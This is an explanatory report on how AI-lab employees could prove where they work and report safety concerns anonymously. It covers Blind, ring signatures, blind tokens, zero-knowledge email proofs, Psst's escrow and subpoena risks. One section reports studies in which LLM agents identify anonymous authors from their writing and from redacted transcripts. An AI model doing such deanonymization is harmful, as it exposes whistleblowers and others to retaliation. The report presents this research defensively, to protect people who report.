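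The login was weaker evidence than it looks, because a person with two Blind accounts could have opened the other one. It also required the colleague to show his employer which account was his. If only five engineers at an AI lab had seen a safety test that somebody described on Blind, a manager could ask all five to log in while he watched. Those who agreed might expose years of posts about their pay and their bosses, and anyone who refused would look guilty. Blind could not prevent this even if it kept every promise it makes about its own records.

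Other South Koreans have gone to the police without knowing whom to accuse. In the spring of 2026 an employee of a public corporation filed a complaint about an April post on Blind that blamed particular managers for the end of a worker's contract. Edaily's *익명 플랫폼 뒤 숨은 악플러…잡을 방법이 없다* (2026) reports the case under a headline meaning that there is no way to catch such posters. The arrest over the Gangnam threat shows that the headline overstates the difficulty, at least when the police treat a case as urgent.

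### Failures that leave no record

None of these cases shows anyone using Blind's own records to trace a post to a named employee. That is encouraging, but it could have happened without becoming public. The public learned of the open server only because a researcher found it and told a reporter. A thief who found it first would have had good reason to keep quiet. The trade in police accounts became a national story only after a customer threatened to stab someone. Customers who used their accounts to praise a product or find a date had drawn much less attention.

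Employers have even less reason to reveal what they find. A company that worked out who had written an embarrassing post could wait a few months and dismiss the author in a round of layoffs, and the author might never learn why.

The short list of incidents is less reassuring than Blind's size makes it look. Blind had 14 million members at 450,000 companies by July 2026, according to 백, but most of their posts concern pay, managers and office life, and nobody tries to trace them. A better measure would be how often determined investigators tried to identify an author and failed, but nobody publishes that figure. The LH and Facebook cases are two such failures, though it is not known how hard the investigators pressed Blind for data in either case.

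The search for the LH author is also weak evidence about posts that contain more personal detail. *"징징대지 말고 퇴사해"* ("Stop whining and quit") (안, 2026) describes a new recruit at a large South Korean company who mocked a colleague with 20 years' service on an anonymous in-house forum, which the article does not name. Other users reportedly went through the recruit's earlier posts and found a name, department, phone number and master's thesis within an hour. The story began as a claim on another forum, so the details may be unreliable, but the method needs no access to a server. Colleagues could use similar details to identify a lab employee who writes about a particular safety test.

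The evidence on authenticity is firmer, because police caught a man who had sold dozens of false labels. Blind could close the gap he used, but it cannot stop employees from selling real accounts. The 2018 exposure had a simpler cause. Blind logged addresses that members had typed into its forms, and a system that never received those addresses could not have exposed them.

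## Can someone prove they work at a lab without giving anyone their email address?

Cryptographers have been designing ways to do this since the 1980s. Blind promises to forget an employee's address, whereas these methods produce a proof that never contains it. Most of them build on digital signatures. A person signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An ordinary signature would identify the engineer who doubts her lab's bioweapons test, so the methods below hide which employee signed, or which employee received a signed credential.

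### A signature by one of several people

Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), imagined a cabinet member who wants to give a journalist a story about the prime minister. Like the engineer, he needs to be believed without being named. With a ring signature, he can list every cabinet member, himself included, and prove that one of them signed the message. All he needs from the others is their public keys. They don't have to agree, or even know they are listed.

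A toy version with three employees, Amir, the engineer and Chloe, shows how this works. Each public key is a power. To lock a number with Amir's key, anyone can raise it to the power 3, divide by 33 and keep the remainder. The engineer's power is 7 and Chloe's is 13. Only the owner of a key can unlock a number, using the secret key. (Real keys are hundreds of digits long. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secrets.)

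1. The engineer hashes her report to a number, say 20. A valid signature consists of three numbers, one for each person, whose locked values add up to 20, again keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33.
2. She picks random numbers for her colleagues, 4 for Amir and 2 for Chloe, and locks them with the public keys. This gives 31 and 8, which add up to 39 and leave a remainder of 6.
3. Her own locked value therefore has to be 14. She unlocks 14 with her secret key and gets 5.
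4. She sends the report, the list of three people and the numbers 4, 5 and 2.

A journalist can lock each number with the matching public key to get 31, 14 and 8. These add up to 53, which leaves a remainder of 20, matching the report. But he cannot tell which number the signer calculated and which two were picked at random. Amir, for example, could have picked 5 and 2 at random and used his own key to get 4. Every valid set of numbers is equally likely whoever signs, so even someone with unlimited computing power could only guess who signed, with a one in three chance of being right.

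Simple addition is too weak for real use, because a forger can sometimes find numbers that give the right total without any secret key. Rivest and colleagues instead pass the locked values through a chain of encryption steps that depends on the message, and the last output has to equal the first input. Each extra name adds only one or two multiplications, so a list of hundreds of names is practical.

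A ring signature requires no issuer and has no manager who could later reveal the signer. The journalist only has to be sure that the public keys belong to real employees. But the listed colleagues might object, since the engineer has made them all suspects without asking them.

### Keys for people who have none

Most employees don't have a public key that outsiders can look up. *Crypto-Book* (Maheswaran, Jackowitz and colleagues, 2014) proposes a group of servers that create keys for people's social-network accounts, whether or not the owners asked for them. Anyone can get an account's public key. To get the secret key, the owner logs in to the social network, and each server then sends one part. Assembling the key requires every part, so it stays safe as long as one server is honest.

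The engineer could build a ring from her colleagues' Facebook accounts and sign a document with it. For a ring of 100 people, signing took 0.56 seconds and checking the signature took 0.38 seconds. The researchers also built Crypto-Drop, which adds these signatures to SecureDrop, a system that newsrooms use to receive documents from anonymous sources.

Collecting the key is riskier than using it. If the engineer is the only person at her lab who has ever collected one, and a signed report appears the same day, the other 99 names don't protect her. Crypto-Book therefore lets a user anonymously ask the servers to invite a whole list of people, in the hope that several will collect their keys. But a sudden batch of invitations to a lab's staff might alert the lab.

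Crypto-Book uses linkable ring signatures, which let a reader tell when the same unnamed person made two signatures. But anyone who later obtains a secret key can test whether it was used to make an old signature. If the lab got the engineer's key, it could confirm that she had signed the report. The original ring signatures don't have this weakness.

### A token the issuer cannot recognize

An anonymous credential is something like a ticket that the issuer cannot link to its recipient when someone uses it. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed the idea in the 1980s. *Anonymous credentials* (2026), an illustrated introduction, explains his version, which relies on a blind signature. The issuer makes this signature without seeing what it is signing.

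The arithmetic from the ring example works here too. Suppose the issuer's public power is 3 and its secret power is 7.

1. The engineer picks a random serial number, 5, and a random number to disguise it, 2.
2. She raises 2 to the power 3, multiplies the result by 5 and gets 40. She sends the issuer the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7.
3. The issuer checks that she is an employee, raises 7 to its secret power and returns the remainder, 28.
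4. She divides 28 by 2 to remove the disguise. The result, 14, is the issuer's signature on the serial number 5.

Anyone can check the signature by raising 14 to the power 3 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5, the serial number. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28. Another employee with a different serial number and disguise could have sent the same 7, so when someone submits 5 and 14 to a reporting channel, the issuer cannot tell which employee they belong to.

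The channel accepts each serial number only once. Without that limit, a thief or a dishonest employee could copy one token endlessly, and every copy would look like a different person. Privacy Pass applies the same principle to show that a website visitor has passed a check. Cloudflare and Apple use it widely, according to the second part of *Anonymous credentials*.

Blind could adopt this with few changes to its sign-up. It would email a code as it does now, blind-sign a token for anyone who entered the code correctly, and let the user open a new account with the token. Blind would still see every address, and a badly secured log could still expose them. But if users waited a while before using their tokens, the records of the exchange wouldn't show which address belonged to which account. Blind could also stop one employee from opening several accounts by keeping a list of addresses that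 had received a token.

If the lab issued the tokens, no outsider would need the engineer's email address. The lab would have to give tokens to all staff automatically, because an employee who asked for one would seem to be preparing a report. The lab could also change its signing key every month so that former employees' tokens expire.

But the lab could stop issuing tokens at any time, or issue extra ones to itself and post as invented employees. It could also secretly use a different signing key for each person, then identify who sent a report by checking which key signed its token. To prevent that, the lab would have to publish a single key, and employees' software would have to refuse tokens signed with any other.

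### Proving something about a company email

Lab employees already have emails that their employer has digitally signed. A company's mail server usually adds a DKIM signature to each message it sends, covering the body and headers such as the sender, recipient and subject. The company publishes the matching public key in the domain name system, the internet's address directory, so anyone with the message can check which domain sent it. Large email providers have used DKIM consistently since about 2017.

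The engineer could prove that she has a work mailbox by showing someone a signed email, but the email contains her address. A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem by proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Her computer runs the signature check privately and produces a short proof that the check succeeded. Londhe, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification*, describe a system that proves two things together:

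- The user has a message and a valid signature on it from the mail server with this public key.
- The text that the user has chosen to reveal, such as the domain after the @ sign, really comes from the right place in that message.

The person checking the proof receives the public key, the revealed text and the proof, but neither the message nor its signature. Making a proof took Londhe and colleagues 3.8 to 33 seconds on a recent MacBook Pro, depending on the length of the email and the proof system.

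The choice of email matters, because anyone who has corresponded with the lab has messages with its digital signature, whether or not they work there. ETHGlobal's *zkblind*, a hackathon prototype, uses the welcome email that a company sends to new staff. Its developers wanted to avoid Blind's verification emails, which employers can block. The prototype also ties each proof to a random identity that the user creates, so nobody else can copy the proof and use it as their own.

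A welcome email shows that someone joined the company, but not that they still work there. Many DKIM signatures include the time of signing, and a user can prove that time without revealing the rest of the message. A channel could therefore exclude most former employees by requiring an email from the past month. But some company systems don't sign internal messages, and an employer may log what its staff download or forward.

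A lab could invent employees by signing welcome emails to people who don't exist, a weakness shared with Blind's check. Companies also replace their DKIM keys, typically every 6 to 24 months, so a channel needs a reliable record of which key belonged to the lab when it signed the email. The software was immature for years. An early description reproduced in ZkBlind's *ZK Email Verify*, a separate project with a similar name, advised against any production use, partly because nobody had audited the code.

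StealthNote, a working message board, uses a Google login instead of an email. When someone signs in with an employer's Google Workspace account, Google issues a signed token containing the person's name and email address. Aztec's *StealthNote* explains that the app adds a hash of the user's message to the token, so Google's signature covers the message too. A zero-knowledge proof then hides the name and address, so readers see only the message and the organization (mempirate, 2025). This works only if the company uses Google Workspace and its administrators don't block the app.

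### Stopping one person from posing as many

An employee with one signed email could make a hundred proofs from it, and they would seem to come from a hundred unnamed colleagues. The usual remedy is a nullifier, a tag that the user's software calculates from a secret and the name of the channel. The same secret always produces the same tag on the same channel, so the operator can reject a second attempt, but nobody can work backwards from the tag to the secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the user calculated the tag correctly. Some designers also include the date. ETHGlobal's *Disphorea*, a message board, uses a tag that changes with each time period, so members can't post twice in one period but can post again in the next.

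The secret is hard to choose. If the engineer can pick any random number, she can pick another later and pose as a second person. Her work address would be unique to her, but the lab could find it by trying every staff address, as with hashed addresses. A secret taken from the text of her welcome email would be harder to guess, but the lab's mail server may still have a copy.

Londhe and colleagues acknowledge that a mail server that can read the message may be able to link the tag to the user, and they conclude that anonymity and uniqueness are in tension. They suggest an encrypted email provider as a partial remedy. That may help someone proving a fact about a personal account, but a lab employee cannot choose her employer's mail system, and her employer is who she most needs to hide from.

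Other designs avoid the problem by bringing in another party. In Crypto-Book, independent servers issue the secret key used to make the tag, so the employer never has that key. With blind signatures, an outside issuer can give each employee only one token. For a lab channel, either seems safer than a tag that the lab can recalculate from its own mail archive.

A tag can also help a moderator ban someone without learning who they are. Shroyer's *Wispy* describes a prototype for anonymous posts in Signal group chats. If a moderator bans the author of a post, the author's own software has to process the ban before it can produce a valid proof for another post. But each ban leaves fewer people who could have written the next message. A malicious moderator could ban members to learn something about those who remain.

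### The Harvard and Psst tools

Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, runs a "digital safe" meant to keep a report sealed until others match it. Psst needs to know that each report comes from an insider. In 2025 it worked with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, whose engineers built three ways to check this through systems that companies and their staff already use. Nora Trapp, a senior engineer on the project, says they avoided Blind's method of emailing a code to a work address because the employer could see the email.

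**The office network.** Many large organizations have their own blocks of network addresses, so a server can tell when a visitor is connecting from inside one of them. But the employer can normally see which sites its staff visit, so the tool hides the destination with domain fronting. The employee's browser opens an encrypted connection to an innocent-looking website. The encrypted request includes an instruction for the company that relays the site's traffic to pass it to Psst. Psst's server checks the network address and returns a signed token confirming that an anonymous user was recently on that organization's network.

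A visitor on the office Wi-Fi might also pass this check. Smaller organizations often have no address block for a server to look up, so the check might not work for some AI labs. Several large cloud companies, including Google and Amazon, have blocked domain fronting, which hides a connection's real destination, since 2018. An employer that inspects encrypted traffic on its laptops could also see that destination, so an employee would be safer using her own phone on the office network.

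**A verified LinkedIn profile.** Many people have already verified a work address with LinkedIn for ordinary reasons. A browser extension uses TLSNotary, an open-source tool, to prove that LinkedIn's website shows a verified address at the company, while hiding the name and the full address. The employer receives no new email. The channel has to trust LinkedIn's original check and the notary server, which normally takes part in the encrypted connection to stop users from altering what LinkedIn sent. Former employees can use this method if they verified their address before leaving, which helps people who speak up after resigning but is a drawback for a channel that wants only current staff.

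The third tool generates a random grocery list, which the employee emails from her work account to her personal one. She downloads the email and uploads it to the tool, whose server checks the company's DKIM signature and looks for the list, which acts as a code. Without the list, anyone who had received an email from the company could upload that email and pose as its sender.

To her employer, the employee's message looks like an ordinary note to herself. But the server has to read her address to check the signature, so it apparently receives her name. She has to trust the server's operator not to keep it, as she would have to trust Blind. A zero-knowledge proof over the same email would remove that weakness. The employer might also learn to recognize the lists, since the code that generates them is public.

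None of the three tools seems to be in regular use yet. The Applied Social Media Lab offers a prototype of the network check, a browser plugin for LinkedIn and a live demonstration of the grocery list. According to Trapp, Psst's experience suggests that outsiders seldom pose as insiders at government agencies, large technology companies and universities. Trapp also says the lawyers or journalists who read the reports can weed out false ones. This reasoning is sound for a service with human reviewers, but a public forum would need a stricter check.

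### How the designs compare with Blind

| Design and status | What the operator holds | What the employer sees | Can it exclude leavers? | What limits abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind (in use) | The address during the check, then the account and its posts | A verification email from Blind | Only by checking again | Bans on accounts and some addresses |
| Ring signature with Crypto-Book keys (prototype) | The report, the list of possible signers and a linkage tag | Nothing in its mail system, but perhaps the invitations | Only if the reader checks that everyone listed still works there | The operator can block a tag |
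| Blind-signed token from the lab (a possible design; Privacy Pass uses the method for other purposes) | The report and a serial number | Who received tokens, and when | Yes, with a new signing key each month | Each token works once |
| Zero-knowledge email proof, as in zkblind (prototype) | The proof, the company's domain and a nullifier | The email itself, and perhaps its download | Yes, if the proof includes a recent signing date | The nullifier, which the lab may be able to trace |
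| Harvard network check (prototype) | The network address during the check, then a signed token | A connection to an ordinary-looking website | Mostly, since leavers lose access to the network | People who review the reports |
| Harvard LinkedIn check (prototype) | Proof of a verified company address, without the name | Nothing new | No | People who review the reports |
| Harvard grocery list (live demonstration) | The email, apparently with the sender's address, during the check | A note sent to a personal account | Yes, at the time of the check | People who review the reports |

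For an AI lab, the most practical improvement on Blind is probably a blind-signed token from an outside organization that staff trust. The issuer would learn who joined, which the zero-knowledge designs avoid, but it could not tell from its records who wrote what. It could also limit each employee to one token without using a tag the lab could trace. The cryptography is already widely used, and employees could join long before they had anything to report.

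Under any of these designs, an employee can give or sell her credential to someone else, as people have done with Blind accounts. To stay anonymous, she also has to hide her home network address, because the operator could use it to identify her even if her proof of employment doesn't include her name. Crypto-Book and Wispy leave this to separate tools, such as the Tor network, which passes traffic through several computers to hide where it came from.

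An anonymous proof of employment doesn't stop the content of a report from identifying its writer. Shroyer says Wispy doesn't protect users from being identified by their writing style or telltale ideas, and suggests they have a language model reword their posts. Rewording can disguise a habit of leaving out commas, but the details of the safety test could still identify the engineer, and without them there would be no reason to investigate.

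Verified anonymity works best when everyone is saying the same thing. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to stand together against the Pentagon's demands over military use of AI. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the organizers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, promised to verify signatures and let people withhold their names. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the letter soon had more than 450 signatures, all from verified current employees and about half of them anonymous. Because hundreds of people signed the same text, its wording couldn't identify any one of them. The engineer's report would lack that protection because it includes details of a test that few people saw.

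## How anonymous is a report that only a few people could have written?

Suppose the engineer's lab has 4,000 employees. Forty of them had access to the results of the bioweapons test, and eight, including her, attended the meeting where the team agreed to record a pass. If she reports only that the lab rushes its safety tests, any of the 4,000 could be the author. If she says how many questions the model refused, the author is almost certainly one of the 40. If she repeats a remark from the meeting, she cuts the anonymity set to eight. Her employer can narrow down the possible authors by comparing the report with the access list and the calendar invitation, however well the channel hides her name.

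Real labs are about this size. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). Hiring on that scale makes it harder to identify someone with a general complaint, but it does little to protect the engineer's anonymity unless the new colleagues also see her test.

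Safety teams are much smaller. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. She counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI. These figures are rough and go out of date quickly. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains.

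The xAI team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, so a report from "a member of xAI's safety team" would hardly have been anonymous. Naming an office can also narrow the set of possible writers. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the UK arm had an average of 110 staff that year. California's SB 53 covers employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and most of them belong to small groups like these.

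### From eight suspects to two

An investigator will suspect the engineer most, because she objected aloud at the meeting and the other seven people said nothing. If the investigator judges her five times as likely to have written the report as each of the others, the probability that she wrote it is 5/(5 + 7), or about 42%.

Now suppose the channel checks employment by emailing a code to a work address, as Blind does. The lab's mail logs show that only the engineer and one other person from the meeting ever received a code. If there is no other way to register, the investigator can rule out the remaining six. The engineer's share becomes 5 out of 6, or about 83%.

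Privacy researchers often summarize this kind of uncertainty with entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p bits, where p is each suspect's probability of having written the report. The effective anonymity set size, 2^H, is the number of equally likely suspects that would leave an investigator just as uncertain. Eight equally likely suspects give 3 bits and an effective size of 8. Once the investigator takes the engineer's objection into account, the engineer contributes 0.53 bits and each of her seven colleagues about 0.30, so the total falls to 2.62 bits and the effective size to about 6.1.

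| What the investigator knows about the author | People who fit | Probability that it is the engineer | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at the lab | 4,000 | 0.025% | 4,000 |
| Had access to the result | 40 | 2.5% | 40 |
| Attended the meeting | 8 | 12.5% | 8 |
| Attended, and the engineer objected aloud | 8 | 42% | 6.1 |
| Had also registered with the channel | 2 | 83% | 1.6 |

The effective size can make the engineer look safer than she is, because it averages over all the suspects. Her 42% chance of being the author is the same as in a group of only 2.4 equally likely people, even though the effective size is 6.1, close to the original eight. Someone deciding whether to report should look at her own probability, and a channel operator deciding whether a report is safe to pass on should look at the most likely suspect's.

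The factor of five is a guess about how a manager would think. With a factor of two, the probability that the engineer wrote the report would be 22% before the mail logs and 67% after them. With a factor of ten, it would be 59% and then 91%. The logs raise the probability a lot in every case, and a better-designed channel could avoid creating them.

These figures are the probabilities that the investigator is right, so at 42% he is more likely to be wrong. If one of the quiet colleagues wrote the report, the engineer is still the main suspect because she spoke up at the meeting. A manager choosing whom to leave off the next project may not need to be more than 42% sure.

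### Logs, timing and repeated reports

Document systems usually record who opens each file. If the report quotes a draft that only 12 of the 40 opened, and five of those 12 attended the meeting, the number of suspects falls from eight to five.

In the best-known case of this kind, the news site The Intercept obtained a classified US National Security Agency report in 2017 and showed a copy to officials to check that it was genuine. According to the FBI's affidavit, creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and that only one, a contractor named Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer. The emails were apparently about a podcast and unrelated to the leak, but they still led the FBI to Winner, who had leaked the report.

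An employer may also have records from monitoring software. Technology companies can install it on employees' phones and computers and use AI to look for unusual behavior, as TIME noted in an article on Psst.

Timing can narrow the set of possible authors even when the report says very little. If the engineer writes on the night of the meeting, before anyone has circulated the minutes, mentioning that the lab recorded a pass points to the eight people who were there. If two of them were on a long flight when the report arrived, the investigator can probably rule them out. A channel can prevent investigators from using the arrival time this way by holding every message for a random number of hours, but only the author can choose to wait until the minutes have circulated.

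Sending several reports under one pseudonym makes the reporter easier to identify. Suppose any of the eight could have written the engineer's first report. A month later she uses the same pseudonym to report a problem on another project, which 200 of the 4,000 staff know about. If membership of the two groups is unrelated, each of the seven others has about a 5% chance of being among those 200. There is a 70% chance that none of them is, which would leave the engineer as the only person who could have written both reports. The true figure is probably lower, because people who attend the same meetings tend to work on the same projects, but a third or fourth report would narrow the set again.

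The engineer can still answer a recipient's questions if she uses a different pseudonym for each concern. If she reports through a Blind account that she has used for years to discuss her pay and commute, an investigator can use all of those posts to try to identify her.

### Identifying authors with language models

An investigator can also compare a report with things the suspects have written elsewhere. This used to take a skilled person hours, and most anonymous writers were safe because nobody would go to the trouble. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can do it with little human effort.

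The researchers first collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so they knew the right answers. A model summarized each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The researchers then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web and asked it who the person was. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67%, named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

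These people had published their names, so they had probably been less careful than someone trying to hide. The second experiment is closer to the engineer's situation. Anthropic had released partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 who had talked about their past research. It identified nine of them, apparently correctly, got two wrong, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had to check the matches by hand, so the exact success rate is uncertain. A researcher named Li had earlier identified six people from the same transcripts by matching the projects they described to published papers.

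Neither experiment isolates writing style. The agent could use anything in the text, including employers, cities and hobbies, and it did better with more information. In a third experiment, the researchers split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and had models match them. When tuned so that nine in ten of its matches were right, the system found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A single short report therefore gives away much less than a long posting history.

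Writing style alone can still help an investigator identify who wrote a report. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave an LLM agent numerical measurements of writing style and had it reason from them about who wrote a news article. They report high accuracy on large collections of articles, especially when the agent could also use a database.

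The lab's investigator would have an easier job than any of these agents, because he has eight candidates to compare and years of emails, documents and chat messages from each. Even a weak comparison would help him. Suppose it shows that the report fits the engineer's writing three times as well as anyone else's. Her share then rises from 5 out of 12 to 15 out of 22 (68%) without the mail logs, and from 5 out of 6 to 15 out of 16 (94%) with them.

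Multiplying like this is valid only if the clues are independent. If the report sounds like the engineer because it repeats her objection from the meeting, the investigator has counted the same clue twice. A colleague who agreed with her and borrowed her phrases would also sound like her. A manager who gives a chatbot eight people's emails and asks which of them wrote the report probably won't check for either problem.

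### Holding a report until someone else agrees

If the facts in the engineer's report point to eight people, she remains one of eight possible authors however well the channel hides her name. An information escrow can keep her report sealed until a set number of matching reports has arrived, so that she does not come forward alone.

Ian Ayres, a Yale law professor, and Cait Unkovic proposed the idea in *Information Escrows*, a 2012 law review article. One of their main examples was sexual harassment. An employee who is unwilling to accuse a manager alone can leave a complaint with an escrow agent, who keeps it secret and forwards it only if somebody else complains about the same manager.

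Callisto, an American nonprofit, built a system like this for survivors of sexual assault and began offering it on college campuses in 2015. A survivor enters a unique identifier for the attacker, such as the address of a social-media profile. If another survivor enters the same identifier, the system registers a match. In early versions, Callisto passed matched reports to the college. Later it had a counselor with legal training contact each survivor separately to explain their options.

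This suits Callisto's problem because a serial offender may attack several people over many years, each of whom is the main witness in her own case, and they can all name him in exactly the same way. But the engineer's test happened once, in front of a few people, and there is no obvious label that two of them would both use for what was wrong with it.

Psst's safe is the closest existing service for lab employees. As of September 2025, Psst's lawyers matched deposits by hand under legal privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and clients. Depositors could tag their information with an organization, a department and a type of concern. When the tags matched, a lawyer decrypted the deposits to confirm that they were related, then contacted each depositor separately without revealing who the others were or what they had said.

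A depositor has to trust those lawyers not to look early. The Rendezvous Protocol, which Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab designed for Psst, is meant to make that impossible for any one person. Trapp describes how it works:

1. The employee's device encrypts the report so that only the intended recipient, such as Psst or a journalist, can decrypt it.
2. The device splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to several servers, which different organizations run. No server can read anything from its own fragment.
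3. The employee attaches a proof that she works at the company, along with tags for the company and the type of issue, and the servers use these to sort the report.
4. When enough reports with the same tags have arrived, each server sends its fragments to the recipient.
5. The recipient needs fragments from a minimum number of servers. With those, the recipient's own device can put each report back together and decrypt it.

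The recipient doesn't need every fragment, so one server that fails or withholds its fragment cannot block a report. A server that releases its fragment early reveals nothing. If enough servers colluded, they could assemble the encrypted report, but they couldn't read it without the recipient's key. The remaining danger is that the recipient colludes with enough servers, since together they have everything needed to open a single report. The lab has built a working prototype.

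The tags are a weaker part of the design. The Applied Social Media Lab defines a match as two reports with the same company and issue type, and gives "AI safety" as an example type. At an AI lab, one employee might use that tag for a bioweapons test and another for a chatbot that flatters teenagers. The protocol would release both reports, and each author would be the only witness to her own complaint. Narrower tags would prevent this, but two people who saw the same test might label it differently, and their reports would never match. Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder of Psst, has sketched a version in which a closed language model compares the reports themselves, and a lawyer reads them only after a match, according to TIME.

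The lab could also trigger a match on purpose, by inventing an employee who deposits a vague complaint tagged "AI safety" every month. The false match would release the engineer's report to the recipient, even though she asked for it to stay sealed until a colleague agreed with her. The lab itself wouldn't receive the report.

### What a match protects

Matching makes an investigator more likely to suspect that the engineer was involved. Suppose the lab learns that two of the eight people at the meeting reported the test. There are 28 possible pairs, and seven of them include the engineer. If each of those seven is five times as likely as a pair without her, the probability that she is one of the two reporters is 35/56, or 62.5%, up from 42% when there was only one reporter.

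She gains by not reporting alone. The lab can dismiss one person's account as a misunderstanding or a grudge much more easily than two accounts that agree. A recipient with two reports can also pass on only the facts that appear in both, leaving out the remark that only one person remembered. If nobody else comes forward, the lab receives no report and has no reason to look for an author.

Two incomplete reports can also complement each other. Trapp reports that Ed Pierson, who raised the alarm about production of Boeing's 737 MAX and now sits on Psst's board, believes connecting with other Boeing employees could have given the public a fuller picture sooner. At an AI lab, one person may know how the testers worded their questions while another knows what the board heard about the result.

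### What a threshold costs

A threshold also stops some true reports from getting out. Suppose each of the eight witnesses has a 20% chance of reporting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports is 83%, but the chance is 50% for at least two and 20% for at least three.

| Each witness's chance of reporting | One report needed | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
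| 5% | 34% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 83% | 50% | 20% |
| 35% | 97% | 83% | 57% |

Comparing along a single row of the table ignores that an escrow is supposed to make people more willing to report. For the warning to get out as often as it would with no threshold, each witness's chance of reporting must rise from 20% to about 35% with a threshold of two, and to about 48% with a threshold of three. Nobody seems to have measured how much an escrow changes lab employees' willingness to report.

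Witnesses also influence one another and respond to the same facts. Suppose that half the time the problem is so plain that each has a 40% chance of reporting, and half the time nobody would report at all. Each witness's average chance of reporting is still 20%. But at least one person now reports 49% of the time, and at least two do so 45% of the time, so the threshold rarely blocks a report. It does the most harm when a danger is real but only one person has noticed it. The engineer may be that person, because only she reworded the questions.

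The lab might also release the model before a colleague's report matches the engineer's. If she deposits a report, there is a 79% chance that at least one of her seven colleagues will eventually do the same. But if their reports would be spread evenly over three months, the chance of a match in the first week is only about 10%.

An escrow could let her set a deadline after which it passes her report to a lawyer even without a match. She would lose the protection of a second witness, but she would have decided that in advance. Psst's *Safe* already lets people ask for free legal advice immediately instead of depositing information and waiting, which is the better choice when a report concerns a model due out on Friday.

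### Simpler remedies

The engineer can widen the anonymity set by waiting until more people know what she knows. If the minutes of the meeting go to all 40 people with access to the test, and she leaves out anything said in the meeting that they don't mention, there are 39 other possible authors. Even if the investigator still thinks her five times as likely as each of the others, her probability falls from 42% to 5/44, or about 11%, and the set's effective size rises from 6.1 to about 37. The only drawback is the delay, and she may not have time to wait.

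The operator can make the registration records useless to an investigator by enrolling everyone. If all eight people at the meeting have received a code, the mail logs don't distinguish between them, and the investigator's probability stays at 42% instead of rising to 83%. The Guardian's news app applies the same principle through CoverDrop, the system described in the *CoverDrop White Paper*. Every copy of the app regularly sends small encrypted messages, whether or not its user is contacting a journalist, so someone watching the network can't tell which users are. A lab channel could do the same inside an app that all staff already use.

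Paraphrasing can disguise writing style. Zhang and Zhang had their agent explain which features gave an author away, then used the explanation to guide a rewrite. They found that this made authors harder to identify while keeping the meaning. An employee who tries it should use a model running on her own computer, because a lab may keep records of what staff type into its chatbot. She also has to check whether the facts in her report could identify her. "The testers asked each question only once" may be enough for a regulator to start with, and 40 people could have written it. She can withhold the exact wording of question 14 until somebody with authority asks for it.

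Pooling staff from several labs in one channel makes the authors of some complaints harder to identify, because the channel could tell readers only that the author works at one of, say, four companies. If all four test their models in the same careless way, and 40 people at each know it, there are 160 possible authors. But if an engineer describes her own lab's test, her managers will recognize it even if the channel doesn't name the lab. A regulator also needs the lab's name to act on the report.

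The pool is also small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the organizations it counted together had the equivalent of 604 full-time people doing technical AI safety work in 2025. A larger pool does little to stop the automated matching that Lermen and colleagues tested. When they matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, increasing the number of candidate accounts from 1,000 to 89,000 lowered the share of people they found only from 68% to 55%.

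## Can a court or the police make a channel reveal who wrote a report?

A US court can order a channel operator to hand over any record that might identify an author, but the operator can't produce records it doesn't have. If Blind deletes the link between work addresses and accounts, as it says it does, it couldn't give a court the engineer's name. It might still have to hand over the network addresses she connected from, and those could lead to her home. A company that sues over a post usually has to show some evidence before it can get such an order, but a federal grand jury, a group of citizens that investigates possible crimes with prosecutors, usually doesn't.

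### What an order can reach

Many of the leading cases involve Glassdoor, a website where workers review their employers without giving their names, though it asks them for an email address. In 2017 a grand jury sent Glassdoor a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, seeking much more than email addresses. *Court Says Glassdoor Must Disclose Anonymous Reviewers’ Information in Grand Jury Proceedings*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, says the subpoena covered network addresses, the date and time of each post, usernames, résumés, credit card details and payment histories.

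A channel for safety reports has no need for résumés or credit cards, but some records tend to survive even when an operator tries to keep little:

- Network addresses, because a server needs one to answer a visitor and most server software logs it automatically. The address leads to an internet provider, and a second subpoena can make the provider name its customer.
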